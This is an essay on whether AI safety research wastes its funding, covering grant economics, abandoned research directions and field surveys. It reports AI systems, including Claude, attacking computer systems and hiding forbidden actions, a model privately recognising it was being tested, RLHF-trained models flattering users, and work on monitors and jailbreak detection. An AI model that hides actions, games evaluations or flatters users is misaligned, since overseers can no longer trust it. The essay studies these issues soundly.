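When rare successes are used to justify a programme, it can be hard to tell from its failures whether it is working. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) accepts that a single success can justify many failures, but points out that governments must decide whether to renew a programme before anyone can measure how often one-in-a-thousand ideas occur. ARPA-E was modelled on DARPA, the military agency that helped create the internet. It received its first funding in 2009 and had no comparable success by the time of the paper.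 If one project in a thousand succeeds, there is a 74 percent chance that 300 projects will all fail. In a hopeless field they would certainly all fail, so 300 failures do little to distinguish the two cases.

A defender can fairly reply that the argument covers only productive fields, and astrology isn't one. But the defender then has to show that AI safety is productive, and the failure rate isn't evidence of that. Better evidence would be a method that works in a small trial, for example, or a result that engineers rely on when they build something.

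Someone defending a high failure rate can also write down the odds of success in advance and accept that a long enough run of failures would be evidence against those odds. If no number of failures would lower their confidence, their argument is no better than an astrologer's.

### The next million dollars

A field can be worth far more than it has cost and still be a bad place for more money. *EA Concept*, an introductory page on thinking at the margin, explains this with water and diamonds. Water is more valuable overall because people die without it, but someone with plenty of water would still rather have another diamond than another gallon. Marginal value, the value of the next unit, can be much lower than the average.

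Suppose the first $100 million spent on a field returns $220 million and the next $100 million returns $60 million. The field has returned $280 million on $200 million, so its average return still looks good, but the second $100 million was a mistake. The argument from normal waste is about the record of whole fields, and therefore about averages.

Rapid growth makes the difference more important. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. It has shortened its investigations of grants, and its main limit is now staff time. The quality of the additional grants may be falling, but the organisation says it still turns down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. Neither fact shows what the last million dollars achieved.

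The best reply is that marginal value can also rise. A small group may be unable to run a certain kind of experiment until it can afford enough computing power, so the money that gets it there is worth more than the money before. Early spending also trains people and establishes organisations that can use later money well. These are good reasons to expect high marginal value in particular cases, but someone still has to identify them, since some other groups will already have more money than they can use well.

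### Better uses of the money

Even a profitable project is a poor choice if the same money would do more good elsewhere. Funders have serious alternatives, such as proven global health programmes. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that the organisation's grants to such programmes have saved over 100,000 lives.

Defenders of AI safety research usually answer with the size of the danger. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, turns this answer into a calculation. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone within about ten years, half of which spending could in principle remove. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, and at that price the removable part of the risk is worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP. Jones then assumes that each additional dollar removes less risk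 than the one before. Under that assumption, the best amount to spend is zero if

ξ × T × W < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is the value of removing the risk, in years of GDP. Jones's main case has ξ = 0.5, T = 10 and W = 0.6. Their product is 3, and the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero.

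Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the average best amount to spend was 8.1 percent of GDP, but in 33.1 percent of them it was zero. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The simulations support spending more if one accepts their inputs. But Jones chose the range for effectiveness without data on what safety work has achieved, so the 33.1 percent reflects assumptions, not a measured probability. The model also covers every way of reducing the risk, including policy, and doesn't show that research is the best way.

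Jones compares safety spending with ordinary consumption by Americans. Safety spending is harder to justify when compared with other charity. One objection, posted on the forum page *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), is that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for about $5,000. That is 2,000 times cheaper than the $10 million in Jones's model.

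At $5,000 a life, $1 billion would save 200,000 people. To save as many of the roughly eight billion people now alive in expectation, $1 billion of safety research would have to reduce the chance of everyone dying by 1 in 40,000. The required reduction would be smaller if one counted future generations, or if health charities ran out of cheap ways to save lives. But nobody has measured whether $1 billion of safety research reduces the risk by 1 in 40,000, by much more, or not at all. A funder can learn very little about this from the usual share of failed projects in other fields.

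### Careless failures

Funders who tolerate a high failure rate can also let careless work continue. Suppose 20 of the 95 failures in the first example happened because nobody had searched the literature or checked the equipment. The portfolio still makes a profit, so the funder may see no need to act. But those 20 projects cost $20 million, and 20 sound attempts with a 1 percent chance each would have had an 18 percent chance of producing another large success.

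Stricter checks can prevent waste but also deter valuable projects. If they stopped 20 careless projects, saving the funder $20 million, but also scared off one that would have returned $200 million, the funder would lose ten times what it saved. This is a good argument against making every applicant prove that a project will work, but not against asking researchers to look for earlier studies or publish their results, because neither requirement excludes an unusual idea.

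### Can a funder stop?

Some people defend uncertain safety research as an option worth keeping open. A funder can stop funding a programme at any time, but once a team breaks up, its members find other jobs and their shared knowledge is hard to rebuild. They therefore favour continuing for now and deciding later. Others argue that funded programmes are hard to end.

The value of the option to stop depends on whether the funder would really use it. Suppose a research direction costs $1 million a year, has a one-in-ten chance of producing something worth $30 million, and will show after two years whether it works. If the funder stops on time, it pays $2 million for an expected return of $3 million. If closing a failed direction takes five more years, the expected cost rises by 0.9 × $5 million to $6.5 million, more than twice the expected return. Even a delay of just over a year would erase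 the expected gain.

Experience in other fields suggests that failing projects are hard to stop without special arrangements. Kerr and colleagues report that large companies struggle to end them because managers fear for their careers and the company can always find a little more money. They also cite work showing that organisations that can't end projects start less adventurous ones. Venture capitalists pay in instalments tied to specific results and often bring in new investors at each round, so that someone with no stake in the earlier decision has to examine the company. Some of the best venture firms abandon projects at among the highest rates.

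Public funders can also end projects that aren't working. Azoulay and colleagues describe how DARPA made more use of milestones in the 2000s and ended projects that missed them. Its programme managers usually stay for only three to five years, which gives them less time to become attached to a project. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* reports that ARPA-E managers can quickly end a project that isn't progressing. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) used the agency's internal records and found that staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to good.

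These examples count against the claim that paid research can't be stopped, but they mostly concern single projects. Ending a research direction means persuading several organisations and perhaps several funders, and ending support for a whole field is harder still. AI safety has some protection because its grants usually have end dates. For example, Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, so somebody will have to decide whether to renew it. But a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, which makes decisions faster but provides less outside scrutiny than venture capitalists get from new investors.

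### When to accept a high failure rate

A funder has good reason to accept a high failure rate if these conditions hold:

- The expected value of the rare successes exceeds the cost of all the projects, even after the funder lowers its estimates to allow for optimism.
- The next grant, and not just the average one, would do more good than the best other use of the money.
- The funder can pay for enough separate attempts to have a reasonable chance of success, or can afford to lose everything.
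- Most failures are cheap, or teach researchers something they could not have learned more cheaply.
- Researchers have already dealt with the faults that are easy to prevent.
- Somebody has the information, the authority and a motive to stop work that is going badly.
- Failed projects do little harm beyond their cost, or the funder has subtracted that harm from the expected value.

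## Which AI safety directions have been abandoned, and what remained of them?

Several AI safety groups have publicly explained why they abandoned or scaled back a research direction. In most cases, the work produced something people still use, though often not what the researchers had hoped for. These cases can't be used to estimate the field's failure rate, because they are the well-known ones and exclude projects that groups dropped quietly.

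### A mathematical theory of agents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began its Agent Foundations research in 2013. Standard models of decision-making place the agent outside its environment, like a player looking down at a chessboard. A real AI system is part of the world it acts on, is much smaller than that world, and may have to reason about itself. MIRI's mathematicians wanted a theory of such systems, though they didn't expect it to give engineers a method for building a safe one. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) called the goal "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without talking nonsense. MIRI compared trying to build safe AI without this understanding to trying to reach the Moon before anyone understood Newtonian mechanics.

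The team's best-known result is logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved, such as the claim that some distant digit of pi is a 7. It treats the probabilities as prices at which traders can bet on the statements. The team proved that a procedure can set these prices well, meaning that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The procedure is far too slow to be practical, and Soares called it "an interesting hint" about how real AI systems might reason.

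In 2017, MIRI started a second programme, which soon became its main focus. It kept the details secret because it feared they would help others build dangerous AI sooner. Engineers train nearly all modern AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a network in many small steps and leaves it hard to understand. MIRI wanted an alternative that people could understand from the start, and its researchers wrote software to test their ideas. In 2018, Soares wrote that none of the researchers expected the work "to die soon".

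Two years later, Soares said in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed". He and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He also thought the work was too slow for a field with a deadline. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to new experiments.

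MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team in 2024, and the members left at the end of June. That January, MIRI (2024) had announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, because it doubted that technical work could succeed in time unless governments slowed AI development. MIRI praised the team's work but said that Soares and Yudkowsky had become pessimistic about getting significant results soon enough. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that the decision process around the closure, and later the search for grants and jobs, had used up much of his research time that year.

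Some of this research continues elsewhere. MIRI said the departing team would carry on as independent researchers. ALTER (2024), an Israeli organisation, reported that its American sister project had hired Alex Appel, who had developed a theory with Vanessa Kosoy about how to reason when none of one's hypotheses is exactly true. Some of MIRI's vocabulary has spread widely, and AI companies now discuss "corrigibility", a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. The theorems have had little visible effect on how those companies train AI.

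Agent Foundations was a partial success. MIRI gave up on it for lack of time, not because anyone had refuted the theory. A commenter on the 2024 announcement estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to the problem, and that many of them made similar assumptions. If so, their failure to solve it is only weak evidence that the problem is too hard.

Outsiders can't tell whether the failure of MIRI's secret programme was avoidable. The theory may have had a flaw that nobody could have foreseen, or the team may have carried out the work badly, in which case part of the loss was avoidable. Secrecy also makes it easier for another team to repeat the failure. MIRI knowingly accepted that risk, and outsiders can't judge whether the results were dangerous enough to justify it. To its credit, MIRI took less than four years to admit that a programme its leaders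 had designed wasn't working.

In a comment on a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), an employee called Agent Foundations a "slam dunk" at the time. The employee also thought that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it produced "(essentially) nothing". The bet may have been right, but someone who can't see the work can't check what its odds of success were.

### Splitting hard questions among many people

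Ought, a nonprofit research lab, tested whether many people, each checking a small piece, could together check an AI system's answer that is too complicated for one person. Several proposals for supervising very capable AI rely on this assumption. They include debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges, and iterated amplification, in which a person and several AI assistants divide up a question and a new AI system learns to imitate the whole group. According to *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation*, Ought studied these proposals using human participants and no machine learning.

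*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* describes an experiment in which researchers created short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step, without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. If a claim was false, at least one step in its argument should have looked implausible.

Ought (2020) reported that people who saw only the claim did no better than chance at judging whether it was true. When the argument had one or two levels of supporting steps, they could tell some true claims from false ones. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

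Disagreement matters because errors compound over the steps of an argument. If a judge wrongly rejects a valid step 10 percent of the time, a sound argument with ten steps has only a 35 percent chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of passing. Giving each step to three judges and taking the majority verdict would raise this to about 75 percent if the judges erred independently. But several judges may misread an ambiguous step in the same way, and adding more judges then helps much less.

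Ought later turned from experiments on people to software based on language models. Its main product, Elicit, which helps researchers find and summarise papers, became a separate company in 2023. A reader of Owain Evans's forum post about the experiments later asked what had happened and what it implied for this approach to alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). The question suggests that Ought's reasons for stopping the experiments never became widely known.

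Others have continued to work on debate, a related idea. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without any help.

Ought's experiments were a partial success. They were small, they gave a reasonably clear answer for one type of argument, and Ought published the full data. However, Ought explained the end of the work less clearly than the experiments, which was an avoidable loss.

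### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Larger language models generally do better at tasks. If they do worse at some, the problem could grow as companies build bigger models, and safety researchers would want to know early. In 2022, Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and colleagues launched the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks at which larger models do worse, with up to $250,000 in prizes. Entrants submitted sets of questions, and the organisers tested them on models of many sizes from several companies.

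The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse, received 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes of $5,000 each, but no entry met the standard for a larger prize. One winning task asked models whether someone had been right to take a bet. In the worked examples, good bets had won and bad bets had lost. The final question described a bad bet that won, and larger models were more likely to call it a good decision. Another task asked models to end a famous quotation with an unexpected word, and larger models more often gave the usual ending.

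Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tested PaLM, a model trained with about five times as much computation as any in the contest, on the 11 tasks. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered every question in the betting task correctly.

The reversals probably happened because many of the tasks contained an easier task that resembled the real one. Small models could do neither and guessed. Medium-sized models learned the easier task, such as judging a bet by its outcome, and so gave wrong answers with more confidence. The largest models could do the real task. McKenzie and colleagues accepted the reversals in their 2023 paper and, because of them, warned against extrapolating a trend in either direction.

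The contest ended as planned after two rounds rather than being abandoned, but most of the trends it found predicted the behavior of larger models poorly. Google had already trained PaLM when the contest began but had not released it, so the wider field could have avoided this problem, although the entrants could not.

The Inverse Scaling Prize gave researchers a useful list of reasons why models fail. One of the winning tasks tested prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in text it is supposed to process. This has become a serious security problem for AI agents. In 2025, Aryo Gema and colleagues applied inverse scaling to reasoning time and found tasks on which models did worse when they reasoned for longer. The contest seems to have been worth the $55,000 in prizes and the cost of running it, although the most alarming interpretation of its results was wrong.

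### Sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model seems to spread many concepts over the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a simpler network that tries to separate them. It converts the list x into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from f. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

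‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f)

The first term measures how far the rebuilt list, x̂, is from the original. The second, weighted by λ, penalises using many entries at once. Researchers then look at which texts make an entry large and try to name the concept it stands for.

Sparse autoencoders became very popular after 2023. In 2024, Anthropic used one to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and turning that feature up made the model mention the bridge in almost every conversation. Google DeepMind published hundreds of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models. Some researchers hoped eventually to list every concept in a model and check the list for signs of deception.

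Nobody knows a model's true concepts, so researchers cannot check a sparse autoencoder's list of concepts against a correct one. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task instead, recognising prompts from users who want something harmful. They compared them with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools available. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results.

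Smith and colleagues trained both methods on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of unfamiliar kinds. Some contained new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to break its rules. Others, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question, only looked harmful. The researchers expected sparse autoencoders to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

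They found the opposite. They scored each method by the probability that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used a single entry from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 entries, it fitted them but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the sparse autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

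Another test suggested that sparse autoencoders discard useful information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the rebuilt list x̂ instead of the original, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, it ranked about one pair in twenty wrongly, instead of one in a thousand.

The team stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, though it kept them as a tool. Besides its own experiment, it had seen other groups get disappointing results when they used sparse autoencoders to steer models or to remove knowledge from them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) had also found that simple methods matched sparse autoencoders on several tasks where the autoencoders had first looked promising.

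### The dispute over the tests

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought that DeepMind had drawn the wrong lesson. Marks argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not beat a linear probe, because the experiment really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts. If they don't, the result counts against interpretability in general as much as against sparse autoencoders. A fairer test would let a person look at the entries and exclude those irrelevant to the task.

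Marks is probably right that the experiment couldn't settle what sparse autoencoders represent. But Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that they should still be useful for tasks people care about, and that good uses should have been easier to find if they were as powerful as many had hoped. This is a strong reply to anyone who wanted a full list of a model's concepts, but a weaker one to Marks, who had treated sparse autoencoders as a rough way to group activations and never expected such a list.

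In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues make a more specific case for continuing, arguing that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. In DeepMind's own work, for example, the team preparing the data found a sparse autoencoder entry that seemed to respond to question marks, and realised that only the harmless prompts included questions. A classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks, so the team removed the difference. Removing it also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in other data without using sparse autoencoders.

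More recent evidence supports the sceptics. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data with known features, because the true features of real models are unknown. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, although they reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the data. A sparse autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well and still miss nearly all of the underlying features.

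Sparse autoencoders were a partial success with considerable avoidable waste. It was reasonable to try them, and nobody could have known beforehand how well they would work. But linear probes date from 2016, so researchers could have compared the two methods two years earlier than they did. Many of the early successes concerned a single example, and the comparisons with other methods varied in quality. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that the team was "initially tricked" by good results that disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative. A commenter on DeepMind's post recalled testing simple methods in 2023 and publishing the results only as one figure in a larger paper, when a separate paper might have saved others some time.

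### From full explanation to practical tools

Nanda (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team had been disappointed by its own and others' progress on that goal, and most existing methods struggled with the long reasoning and complex tasks of current models.

Nanda recommends choosing a problem that matters for safety and measuring progress on a concrete test, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. Researchers should try simple methods first, including reading the model's written reasoning, and develop complex ones only if those fail. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could detect that it was being tested, in which simple adjustments to the model's activations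 worked better than more complex methods. Researchers can still explore, but with a time limit and a practical test at the end. By following these rules, researchers would have caught many of the faults in the early work on sparse autoencoders.

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which had been the best-known advocate of taking a model apart and explaining how the pieces produce its behaviour, made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) announced that the team now gives more weight to work that can help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but most of his reasons for the change concern new demands on the team.

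One demand is for ways to monitor models that no longer write down their thinking. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, so people who read only its written reasoning could miss more. Another demand is for investigations of real incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

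Anthropic still does basic research, so it has not simply abandoned this direction. The team also has a promising replacement for some of its older methods. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in ordinary English and another to rebuild the activations from the description. If the second copy succeeds, the description must have contained much of the information in the activations.

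A newer method keeps the main idea of sparse autoencoders, which is to force activations through a form that people can read and then check whether anything was lost. Subhash Kantamneni, one of its lead researchers, had also led the critical tests of sparse autoencoders. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations rather than truthful descriptions, the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

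The natural-language method might never have existed without the earlier work on sparse autoencoders, but that is hard to establish. Judging sparse autoencoders only by whether researchers still pursue them would miss this possible benefit, but crediting them with everything that came later would exaggerate it.

### Monitors that read activations

Linear probes, which beat sparse autoencoders in DeepMind's test, have reached practical use. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced them in 2016 to study what the layers of a network learn, and researchers later adapted them to look for signs of deception or misuse. They need very little extra compute, because the model has already calculated the activations. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda called them a "really boring technique" that works.

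In January 2026, a Google DeepMind team reported that its research had led to the use of probes against misuse in Gemini, Google's main AI model. The team first had to develop new designs, because probes trained on short prompts often failed on very long ones. Anthropic also runs monitors based on its interpretability tools, though Lindsey wrote that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

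Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if harmful prompts are rare. Suppose 100 of every million prompts are harmful, and a monitor catches 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of the rest. It will raise about 1,100 alarms, of which only 99 are correct. A company can still use it to choose which prompts to check with a slower and more expensive method, since that leaves 1,100 to check instead of a million.

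### Training from human feedback

The most widely used method to come out of safety research is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it in 2017 for goals that are easy to recognise but hard to define. It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, for example, but people can easily say which of two attempts looks better.

The researchers asked people to compare pairs of short video clips and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each clip a score, r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

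1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model gives A and B equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 50 percent. If A scores two points higher, it is 88 percent. The AI system is then trained to get high scores from the reward model. A simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

In 2022, OpenAI used the same method to make language models follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, and other companies adopted the method for their own chatbots. Some critics say the method also sped up AI development.

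Reinforcement learning from human feedback clearly succeeded in making present models more helpful and less offensive, and it reached a mass product in just five years. It is a partial success as a safety method because it trains models to produce answers that people approve of, and these models often flatter users and agree with their mistakes. The method also becomes less reliable when people can't tell whether an answer is good, which is the problem Ought was trying to solve when it asked strangers to judge arguments one step at a time.

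## Does AI safety waste more of its research than other fields?

The evidence so far doesn't show whether AI safety wastes more of its research than other fields. Yearly lists suggest that up to 20 percent of research directions disappear in a year, but a direction can leave a list because someone renamed or overlooked it. A review of 23 early grants found that about a third of those with a clear outcome fell short of expectations, but the grants are too few and too mixed to be good evidence about the whole field.

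### Counting research directions

The field's closest thing to a register is a yearly survey of technical AI safety. The first, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, appeared in 2023. Gavin Leech, one of its authors, complained that the field had no common knowledge of what people were doing, "what is abandoned and why", or what had only changed its name. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) updated the list. Most entries describe a direction in a sentence or two and name its main people and recent papers or posts.

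The survey had 55 active entries in 2023, 61 in 2024 (leaving out a few stubs, mostly about teams at OpenAI) and 74 in 2025. The number of linked papers and posts grew faster, from about 200 to 300 to 800, partly because the authors searched harder.

Matching the 2023 entries to the 2024 list by method and people gives this result:

| Status of the 2023 entry in 2024 | Entries |
|---|---|
| Active, sometimes under a new name or merged with another | 44 |
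| Inactive, under the heading "Graveyard" | 1 |
| Without public results that year | 1 |
| Otherwise missing from the active list | 9 |

Of 55 entries, 11 (20 percent) left the active list within a year. Comparing only the headings would have given a higher figure, because some entries were renamed or merged. For example, "prosaic alignment", the everyday work of tuning models to behave well, became "iterative alignment", a name chosen to be acceptable to the people doing it. Two plans for AI systems that must prove their actions safe became one entry.

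At least three of the eleven missing entries also continued in some form. One was Anthropic's work on getting models to write out their real reasoning so that people can check it. It had no public results in 2024, but by 2025 "chain of thought monitoring", which is much the same idea, had 17 papers and posts. "Safety scaffolds", layers of detectors and filters around a model, reappeared as "safeguards". The AI Objectives Institute no longer has its own entry but appears under other headings. Without these three, the share falls to 8 of 55, or 15 percent.

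An entry can also go missing by accident. Steven Byrnes, who studies how human social instincts might inform the design of safe AI, was listed in the 2023 survey but not in the 2024 one, although he was still doing the same work. His entry was restored after he commented, but a researcher who hadn't read the survey would have stayed off the list.

Most of the missing entries were small. One was a single person's interpretability project with $86,000 in funding, and another was a two-person project, with $60,300, to define disempowerment mathematically. Seven of the eleven have staff estimates, which add up to 21 full-time equivalents. The estimates for the whole 2023 list add up to roughly 500, not counting the thousand or so people who tune commercial models. By that measure, about 4 percent of the labour was in the missing entries, although some people are counted twice in the total and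 several entries have no estimate.

Leech himself had the impression that turnover was much faster. He wrote in 2023 that the active directions had "changed completely" in five years. If 20 percent disappeared each year, about a third would remain after five years (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). For only 5 percent to remain, about 45 percent would have to disappear each year. Turnover may have slowed as the field grew, or Leech may have been exaggerating a little.

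### What is in the Graveyard

The full heading is "Graveyard (known to be inactive)", but the section mostly lists teams. In 2024 it included Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (which had closed that year), MIRI's Agent Foundations team, and "old-school OpenAI", a long list of researchers who had left the company. It also included David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge, although his group at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, is listed as active in the same survey. The 2025 survey lists agent foundations as an active research direction, with ten papers and posts.

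Even the 2024 survey's authors and readers didn't always agree on which research had ended. For example, OpenAI's Superalignment programme had aimed to build an automated alignment researcher. One reader thought OpenAI had dissolved the team completely, while one author thought another OpenAI team was continuing the work. They eventually agreed that people elsewhere in the field were still working on the idea.

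The 2025 Graveyard is probably more reliable. According to the survey's *Methodology* page, the authors contacted people from most of the directions that seemed silent or inactive. But they changed the categories, which they describe as specific to that year, and replaced many entries on people or organisations with entries on types of solution. Apollo Research and FAR.AI, two active safety organisations, lost their entries this way. Matching the 2024 list to the 2025 one would therefore count much continuing work as abandoned.

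The surveys, which are labeled "shallow", were also done quickly. The authors spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025, using only public information. In 2025 they used language models to help sort and format thousands of links. A reader from AE Studio, which has its own entry, then found that the three papers listed in that entry had correct links but invented titles, and that a listed critique didn't exist. The authors and the researchers they had asked to check the draft had missed these errors, though one bad entry doesn't discredit the other 73.

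The biggest problem with using these surveys to measure waste is that an active direction can still be a waste, even if its entry is accurate. The 2024 survey warns that "activity is not the same as progress". The entry for sparse coding, which covers sparse autoencoders, has 44 papers and posts in 2025, the year Google DeepMind's team deprioritized sparse autoencoders. Only one entry has more. If sparse autoencoders were a mistake, these surveys would still record them as a thriving direction. The surveys also can't show how many projects failed within a direction that continued.

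### How some early grants turned out

Grants are easier to judge than research directions because each has a recipient, a budget and a purpose. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, graded grants from a fund that supports AI safety and other work meant to improve the long-term future. The fund made these grants in November 2018 and April 2019, so the recipients had had at least two years to produce something.

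| Grade | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Of the 17 grants with enough information to grade, 11 (65 percent) met or beat expectations and 6 (35 percent) fell short. Another six were unclear. The success rate for all 23 grants was 48 percent if those six all failed and 74 percent if they all succeeded. The unclear grants were larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the others. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40 percent, which is closer to the share of money that went to successful grants than to the share of grants that succeeded.

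Sempere found this disappointing but thought the fund might have been taking the right amount of risk. People who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better. This suggests that a funder could reduce failures by waiting until applicants had proved themselves through unpaid work, but many good applicants can't afford to do that.

The grades measure how grants did against expectations, not how useful they were. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, received $39,000. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere graded the grant as more successful than expected. Sempere also said the real test was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change, which was still uncertain. Another grant paid $50,000 to a community centre in Moscow. It counted as a success, largely on the organiser's word, because the centre survived,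 but the grant didn't fund AI safety research.

Sempere worked alone, relied mostly on short internet searches, and left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest. When he followed up on some recipients who seemed to have produced nothing, he learned that they had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. A quick outside review therefore tends to overstate waste in a field where people often don't publish formally.

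The 17 graded grants weren't a random sample of the fund's work. Even if they had been, the true share of disappointing grants could be anywhere from about 17 to 59 percent. Commenters also told Sempere that the fund had changed a lot by 2021.

There is less evidence about training programmes. The 2023 survey describes MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, as working well "on average, with high variance". That is an informed opinion, but it gives no number to compare with training in other fields.

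### What people in the field regret

Insiders may know about failures that were never made public. Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for FAR.AI and asked them what big mistakes the field had made (*Big Picture AI Safety*, 2024).

The most common complaint, from nine of them, was that the field relied too much on long theoretical arguments and too little on evidence. Four of the nine said this about the research itself, and two of those four criticised MIRI for depending on idealised models of agents. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher at FAR.AI, said that "the theory-only projects of the past did not work that well" and expected the same of the current ones. Eight people thought the field was too insular. Others criticised its public messaging, its closeness to AI companies, its neglect of policy, or its habit of deferring to a few leading thinkers.

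Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said in an interview that most of what people were doing was probably a mistake, and that much of it was around three times worse than it would be if they understood the situation better. If he was right, the loss from badly chosen projects would be far greater than the lists or grants show. But his figure was offhand, and people in most fields would probably say something similar about their colleagues.

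Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended the early theory by saying that when MIRI did much of it, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He now thinks the best work is all empirical, but that empirical work looked much less promising three or four years earlier. This is a good defence against the charge of avoidable waste, since researchers can't be blamed for not using models that didn't exist. But it doesn't excuse anyone who continued with the same theory out of habit once the models were available.

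McLean warns against treating the interviews as a survey. The questions changed over time, and someone who didn't mention a mistake may still have agreed that it was one. Everyone interviewed took the risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Several interviewees criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview.

### Reasons to expect more waste

The strongest reason to think AI safety wastes more of its research is that it has no final test of success. A drug company eventually learns whether patients got better. Many safety researchers want to know whether a method would restrain a system far more capable than any they can test, so they have to rely on substitute tests. A research direction can do well on its own substitute tests for years without getting closer to that goal. This would increase waste but reduce the number of abandoned directions, because researchers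 would see fewer clear signs to stop.

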